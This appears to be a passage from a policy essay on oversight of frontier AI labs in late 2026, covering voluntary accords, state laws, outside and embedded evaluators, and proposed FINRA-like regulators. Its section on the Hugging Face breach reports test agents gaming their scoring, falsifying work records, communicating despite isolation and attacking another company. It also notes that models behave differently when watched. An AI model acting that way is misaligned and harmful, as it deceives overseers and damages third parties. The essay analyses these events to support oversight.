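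The accord explicitly includes training, so it covers activity inside a lab more clearly than the AI Act does. If OpenAI had followed it fully in September, an auditor might already have asked why staff would need two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, it provides for no penalties and no supervising agency. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, whether anyone must publish the results, or what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

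On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards they must audit against. That might be useful if the auditors helped to write the standards, but the statement leaves that task to the companies.

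The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for this arrangement. It argues that detailed rules written in advance can hold back innovation, whereas the accord lets companies and auditors adapt as models change. Companies can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license any. An audit can also find a faulty process before it causes harm. If an accident happens anyway, the audit record helps a court decide whether the company was reckless or whether even the best existing practice would have missed the danger.

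Flexibility is valuable while nobody knows which safety tests are best. A law that had required OpenAI to monitor its models by reading their reasoning would have become less useful when the company trained Astra. A law could instead let a company choose how it detects misbehaviour, but require it to prove to an outside assessor that its method works, against a standard the company did not set.

The Cato Institute also reports an argument that the accord is enforceable. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that publicly promises safeguards but does not provide them may be deceiving its customers. If a lab falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC would have a fairly strong case.

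The FTC would have a weaker case if the auditor had done the check, found the monitoring poor and accepted the lab's promise to improve it. The lab could reply that it had kept to the accord, which requires "robust" controls without defining the word. An FTC case would also come after the lab had broken its promise, and could take a long time. Like California's fines for breaking a published framework, the threat of an FTC case also gives companies a reason to promise less.

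The Cato Institute objects that a new lab that never signed the accord would have made no promise to break, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. The accord also does not state what the government may do to a company that fails to meet its terms, so the public cannot be sure that officials have enough authority to act, and labs cannot be sure that this authority has limits. The Institute worries that officials could abuse their discretion by imposing sanctions with little justification, and it cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence.

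### The Paris declaration

Governments have also tried to agree on common commitments. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

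The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and build ways to shut them down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories also want to publish evaluation results, except for sensitive details, in a standard format and collect them in one public place. Comparable results from several labs would be very useful, since safety is hard to measure partly because each company changes its tests from model to model.

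The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussions, but none of their countries was among the first signatories. No official EU representative took part, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the meeting did not include the European Commission, which can already fine a frontier lab up to 3% of its turnover.

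The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), but the signatories agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. For now, the declaration adds a public promise that critics can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to, and puts no new obligation on Google or Meta.

### State laws

American states have passed binding rules, while the federal government has relied on promises. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, and the state can fine developers that break their own frameworks. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally.

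This gives California information that most governments lack, but the company does the assessment and writes the summary, and the state has no inspectors who can enter the lab to check them. Two other California measures concern who might do that checking. SB 813 deals with private organisations that would verify AI safety, and AB 1405 deals with registering AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. The office will be a dedicated oversight body, but it will mainly collect and publish information, and it cannot order a lab to stop training a model.

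Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of the companies' compliance from 2028, according to Tam's survey of the state laws. An auditor checking compliance can find that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run, but is less likely to find that the test was a poor one unless the law lets the auditor question the lab's methods. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028, when the audit requirement begins.

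### Where the four powers exist

The table shows what each authority can do about a frontier lab under the arrangements in place in early December 2026.

| Authority | Inspect | Require | Stop | Punish | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, but so far it is known only to have asked questions | Yes | Only on the EU market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Panel of 60 outside experts |
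| UK AISI | With the lab's agreement | No | No | No | About $80–90 million a year |
| US centre (CAISSI) | With the lab's agreement | No | No | No | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISSI | Conditions on exports | Can block foreign access to a model | For breaking export controls | – |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Has demanded incident reports, without a stated penalty | No | No | Four leaders from other agencies |
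| FTC | During an investigation | Only through a case | Only through a case | Possibly, for broken public promises | – |
| California | Only through companies' reports | A published safety framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation | – |

The AI Office is a dedicated oversight body for models sold in the European Union. It has all four powers over them, and its fines are large enough to matter to a rich company. Its supporters still have to show that it will use its stronger powers and that its experts can tell good safety evidence from bad. Its first evaluation of a frontier model over a lab's objections will provide much better evidence on both points than its letters have.

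In the United States, the powers are divided among different authorities. The Commerce Department can block a model's export, the FTC may be able to punish a company for breaking a promise, and California can fine a lab that ignores its own framework. The fifth premise would be false if these authorities shared what they knew and acted on it together. The dispute over Mythos and Fable suggests that they do not yet do this reliably, since even within one department the testers had little effect on the decision.

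The premise that there is no dedicated oversight body is most accurate for training and internal deployment. When OpenAI's model reached the internet on 20 September, no public body had a clear power to order the company to end the run. AISI and CAISI could have examined the model only if OpenAI had agreed. The AI Office could ask what had happened and California could receive a report, but only afterwards. The auditors that the companies have promised to hire could examine such runs more closely, but they would also depend on the companies for access and pay.

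## Outside evaluators and what makes them independent

Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research know more about frontier models than almost anyone else outside the labs, and in 2026 labs began to give them internal access. If these groups could examine a lab's riskiest work and make the lab fix the problems they found, the fifth premise would be false. Whether they can depends on who pays the evaluator, who grants it access, who decides what it publishes, and who must act on its findings.

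An evaluator can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Auditors of large American companies do badly on payment, because the companies they audit pay them. But executives break the law if they mislead the auditor, and the company must publish the auditor's opinion with its accounts. A company that can't get its accounts audited may lose its stock exchange listing.

Payment can still compromise an audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

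Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The borrower usually pays the agency and supplies much of the information, but the agency decides the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rules allowed some funds to hold only highly rated bonds, which made this conflict of interest worse because borrowers had more to gain from a lenient agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. Giving AI evaluators more power could also worsen their conflict of interest if labs still chose and paid them.

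### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

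Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The agents expected the program to check how they had reached their answers, so they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified parts, all of them small.

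Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract to it. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then again in August to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data. After they noted in a second report to OpenAI that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. An evaluator who can do no more than describe the gaps in its evidence therefore has some influence, at least over a company that wants a credible report.

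The investigators spent a total of six days on site. Three people reading for eight hours a day would have had 144 hours, but reading the 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

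METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for AI models. If those credits were for OpenAI's own models, as seems likely, the AI that did the analysis was similar to the AI under investigation and may have shared its blind spots.

OpenAI controlled access and chose the dates that the investigators could examine. Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators could therefore report what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI was correcting it properly.

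OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators had sent more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning to OpenAI, which let them publish 30 word for word. They stated that the report mentions every other removal that was important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but it is much better than having no idea what is missing.

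METR accepts that it relies on good relationships with the labs. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment removed one kind of pressure, but METR still needs access that only the labs can give. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

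A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary. The government funds the NTSB, which can demand evidence and publishes its own findings. But the NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations, and it could not have grounded Boeing's aircraft itself.

Public authorities can act on a breach even if the investigators can't. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can force a company to hand over records, which METR could not do. But a lawsuit begins after the harm, and California still has to prove its allegations. If the figure of 80 is roughly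 right, the investigators' six days on site covered only one of many incidents.

### An engineering failure or a warning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts most warnings about catastrophic AI, regards incidents like this one as engineering failures. The facts partly support him, since OpenAI isolated its agents badly and gave some of them impossible tasks. Better engineering would probably have prevented the attack.

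Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The transcripts support her view, because they show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining it anyway. Bad isolation explains how they were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why they went ahead when they knew it wasn't part of their tasks.

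Outsiders should investigate on either view. The NTSB investigated flight 1282 even though missing bolts are an engineering failure. The disagreement matters more for what investigators need to see. They can test the repaired system if bad isolation was the whole problem, but they need to study the training if it taught the agents to cheat.

METR wants a full investigation to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the training runs that had encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the company's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

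### Why a check at release comes too late

The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The harm came from a test inside the company rather than a customer's use of a released product, so a check on the internal model before its release would have come after the attack.

Even an earlier test might have missed the danger if it examined only the models, because part of the problem was that OpenAI's computer systems let supposedly isolated agents communicate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, so evaluators need to see how the company uses it. Until recently, labs often gave outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo's chief executive,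 Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a clever misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

Outside testing had given some warning. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in test environments unusually often. A month later, agents running on that model and others were trying to cheat on a much larger scale. METR's result did not predict an attack on another company. It was still a good reason to check the isolation of any test that used the model, but nobody had the authority to make OpenAI do that.

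### Money, time and people

Outside evaluators have much more money than they used to. Over six months of 2026, METR reportedly secured about $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. But even the full $71 million would cover less than a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on computing power at the rate of early 2026.

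Most evaluators are nonprofits, and it is unclear who will pay for many more of them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the field needs a viable business model. Philanthropy keeps evaluators independent of labs' money, but donors may not want to pay for permanent teams at every frontier lab. If the labs paid, funding could grow with the industry, but this would create the conflict of interest that damaged company audits.

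More money would not give outside testers more time. Some testers told Axios that labs now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was one reason it drew no firm conclusion about the model. Testers also often share a single connection to the model with a limit on requests, so a group that could afford 10,000 runs may finish only a fraction of them before release.

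Safety tests quickly become outdated. Many models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, so evaluators can learn little from the scores about which model is more dangerous. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of one such test from serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal told Axios that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and a lab's next model could make it obsolete.

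Qualified people may be the scarcest resource. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every kind of job in the team it audits. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes his warning that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

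### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host such evaluators, give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and let them publish their findings. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. The two had announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a business group together. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should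 have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture fails that test, as Arthur Andersen would have. Accenture may still do careful work, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable report from it.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR is stronger. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic's staff can share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators may not hold shares in the company or receive funding from it. Anthropic can't forbid METR from publishing an analysis of risks, incidents or safety practices, but it can ask for redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Amodei had also promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding just because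 it was unfavourable.

Six people is a small team for a company of about 5,300, but it is about a fifth of METR's staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and he compares it unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted with the agreement and hoped it would become standard. Both reactions are reasonable, because the team will probably find real problems but can't show that the areas it had no time to examine are safe.

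Redaction can matter even when a company allows publication. In a separate study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Cotra, who did not present herself as one of the study's authors, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic wrote the policy and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. METR can disagree publicly but cannot make the company apply the policy differently.

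Some critics think embedding evaluators in labs threatens their independence. Chiodo worries that evaluators who have desks at a lab and go for drinks with its staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, although each new team would need time to learn how the lab works.

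Models may also behave differently with insiders. In August the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that it had given models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. When that was an AI lab employee, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who appears to a model as an employee might see slightly better behaviour than the public gets. Chiodo wants evaluators to sample what a model does when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling does not help people anticipate new problems.

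### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedding before Altman's promise. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the researchers' computers never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected later evaluations to be more open.

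On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table gives their main tasks and terms, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Team or duration | An important limit |
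|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | – | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
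| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | – | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments examine models during training and internal use, so OpenAI has accepted part of the lesson about timing. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. Such an employee could not report a problem to Apollo without the company's knowledge, and staff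 have good reason to be wary of that after the October dismissals.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are credible and their projects worthwhile, but he objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That omission is serious for the fifth premise, because a lab's promises to stop mean little if nobody outside can check whether it keeps them.

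The agreements protect the assessors in some ways. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some authority over the company. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from withholding data merely because it could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can still withhold data for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether those reasons are genuine.

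In September, OpenAI also asked for time to fix any problems assessors find before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about how a model behaves, especially if the company releases the model before the delay ends.

### What a full audit would examine

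In January 2026, well before these agreements, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what stronger outside scrutiny would involve. An auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

1. People deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks.
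2. A model does harm that nobody intended, because it is unreliable or pursues the wrong goal.
3. Someone steals or tampers with a model or with users' data.
4. Harm develops from the way people use AI, such as addiction or encouragement to self-harm.

The auditor would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions. It would have secure access to models' inner workings, training processes and records of how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with those records could check Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research computing goes to safety, which outsiders now have to take on trust.

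Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, the highest level anyone reached in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of the company's risks. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs.

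AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would take much less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. This standard is very demanding because a lab could hide a training run or show auditors a different model from the one its staff use. Brundage and colleagues want labs and governments to fund research and trials that would make such audits possible.

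METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than OpenAI's agreements do, because it covers much more of the company's work and relies less on what Anthropic chooses to show. But neither lab's arrangement could reach AAL-4, so as of early December 2026 no outsider can rule out that a lab is hiding something serious.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major releases or serious incidents. A lab releasing a flagship model every eleven weeks would need such checks almost continuously.

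To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. It also recommends standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the most lenient auditor. OpenAI's announcement covers conflicts of interest and waiting periods too, but each of its assessors has different terms. Many of the paper's contributors work for groups that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But the paper's proposals would also subject those groups to inspection.

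The inspector would be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would make auditors answerable to someone other than the labs, but it would not by itself make a lab accept an audit or act on one. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on insurers and government buyers to pressure labs to do so. A lab with plenty of cash and many private customers could ignore both and continue training.

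## Proposals for an independent oversight body

The inspector Brundage and colleagues propose could discipline auditors but could not make a lab act on an audit. Other proposals from 2026 would give a body that power. They differ in who would fund it, what law would support it, when it would step in, what it could order and how soon it could start.

An independent oversight body would face three hard cases. A model may do harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A lab may be in another country or may never have agreed to the rules. And AI may speed up research so much that models change greatly within a few months, before anyone can revise the tests.

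### Hassabis's standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. It writes rules, inspects its members and punishes breaches, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and the industry would provide most of the funding. A model would count as frontier-class if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and updated.

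At first, labs would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

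A review before release would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and a lab could avoid the review by keeping its best model for its own researchers.

The lab would keep working during the 30-day review. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the lab's newest internal model could handle tasks about 19% longer by the end. If AI made research ten times faster, it could handle tasks more than five times as long. Hassabis suggested updating the tests quarterly to start with, which might be often enough at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

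### The government's version and the labs' own

US officials were interested in an independent AI regulator partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government overreacted when it blocked or delayed their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg report *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). The AI and financial industries would have helped set its safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would supervise it.

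The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising a self-regulatory organisation, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical experts and security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

The plan for a federally supervised body stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

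In September the three companies were reportedly planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have launched by early December. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside groups that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what the labs' voluntary promises mean in practice. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the government's centre, CAISSI, had too few resources to test them thoroughly.

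SAFA needs no new law, so it could start sooner than any public regulator. A common definition of an incident would also make the labs easier to compare. But nobody has explained how SAFA would enforce its standards, and a lab that disliked a decision could presumably leave. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

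### What FINRA's record supports

Brokers can't leave FINRA so easily. The Cato Institute notes that expulsion can effectively put a firm out of the securities business. That threat gives FINRA much of its power, but it comes from federal law, and SAFA would have no such legal backing.

FINRA's history also suggests that self-regulation needs a strong supervisor. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had more freedom until self-regulation fell short of what the market needed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review disciplinary decisions, change self-regulatory organisations' rules and enforce the law itself, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The model Hassabis wants to copy is therefore the result of decades of growing federal control.

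Even with that control, FINRA failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008. His brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to examine. The SEC did have that authority and missed the fraud too. An AI oversight body that could examine only models being prepared for release would similarly be unable to examine how companies use models internally.

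FINRA also oversees more than 3,200 firms, so it can expel one without much effect on the market or its own budget. An AI body might have five large members. If they funded it equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. Closing one would also disrupt millions of customers. FINRA's experience with small brokers is therefore poor evidence that an industry body would be willing to stop OpenAI or Google.

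The courts may not let such a body act quickly either. When the brokerage Alpine Securities sued FINRA, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues more broadly that people who exercise real executive power must take office by a route that involves Congress, and that FINRA's leaders do not. An AI body would be less vulnerable to legal challenge if it did the inspections and a government agency issued the emergency orders.

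### Who would control the body

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. FINRA's main defence against it is its board, which has a narrow majority of 12 public governors to 10 from the industry. If one public governor regularly voted with the industry, votes would tie, and if two did, the industry would win 12 to 10. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations), describes a similar concern, that public members may gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

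Thomas would also give independent governors a majority of two or three, and each new governor would need the support of both the industry's governors and the independent ones. This would keep out people the labs could dismiss as ignorant or hostile, but it would also let the labs block a candidate they expected to be strict. The supervising agency he proposes would be a better safeguard, because it could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry's version was inadequate.

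Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies should not fund the people who decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs could pay for shared testing equipment and software, while institutions with a record of working in the public interest carried out the evaluations. They also want multi-year agreements that combine the labs' funding with access to models, including ones used only internally, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw its cooperation after a bad result. Dividing the work makes it harder for a lab to gain control of the process, since it would have to influence several organisations instead of one, but it also creates more chances for delay.

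Nguyen and colleagues argue that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would soon hold secrets of great military value, which foreign spies would try to steal. They recommend a small group with security clearances, and separate rules for what the public, the lab and the government may see. Without such rules, officials could classify so much that outsiders could not judge whether the body was doing its job.

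They also warn that the science of testing models is immature. They therefore propose certifying a lab's procedures and monitoring instead of one version of a model, and calling early findings provisional. This suits fast progress better than Hassabis's review, because a sound procedure may still work on the next model after the last model's test results are out of date.

### A stronger version of the industry body

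Thomas's full design deals with internal harm much better than the design it resembles. Enforcement staff would audit labs from the selection of training data to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even if only the lab's own staff would use them. A lab could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The industry body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor could suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

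Such a body would need experts whom the labs also want to hire. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for ten. He proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power. A 1% levy would raise about $180 million a year from Anthropic's use alone, at the lab's rate of spending in the first half of 2026. The levy would solve the funding problem, but experts would still be scarce at first. If the body hired 15 of METR's 30 staff, it would gain a good team, but the labs would lose much of their best outside scrutiny.

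Thomas also wants safety officers inside the labs to hold a licence from the body and be able to warn its board directly. The licence would give them a professional reason to refuse to approve a bad test, and a qualification they could take to another employer. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might have been safer if their contacts with outsiders had been part of a role like this.

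Deciding which companies to include is difficult. Thomas would start with any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 calculations. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, an equally capable model would need only about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations a year later, and its developer would fall outside the rules. He expects to replace the threshold with a test of capability. He would let the supervising agency set that test, because the large labs would have an interest in who gets a vote.

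Open models create a different problem because their developers may have no reason to cooperate and cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Under Thomas's plan, American companies could deploy an open model only if it was on the supervisor's list of cleared models. The public would pay for the first test, which would reduce the burden on small developers. Companies would also have to confirm that they had not weakened the model's safeguards. The rules could control most use by businesses, but Thomas accepts that a determined individual would get around them.

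The body Thomas proposes would need an act of Congress to make membership compulsory. Congress could instead give the same tasks to an ordinary federal agency with the power to block a release, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. An agency would have clearer legal authority and be less beholden to the industry. Thomas prefers the industry body because Congress does not normally let agencies pay civil servants $1 million or skip slow rulemaking procedures. He also expects presidents to control any agency, since they can now dismiss the leaders of independent ones at will, though the supervisor in his own proposal would be open to the same pressure.

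### Amodei's call to slow down

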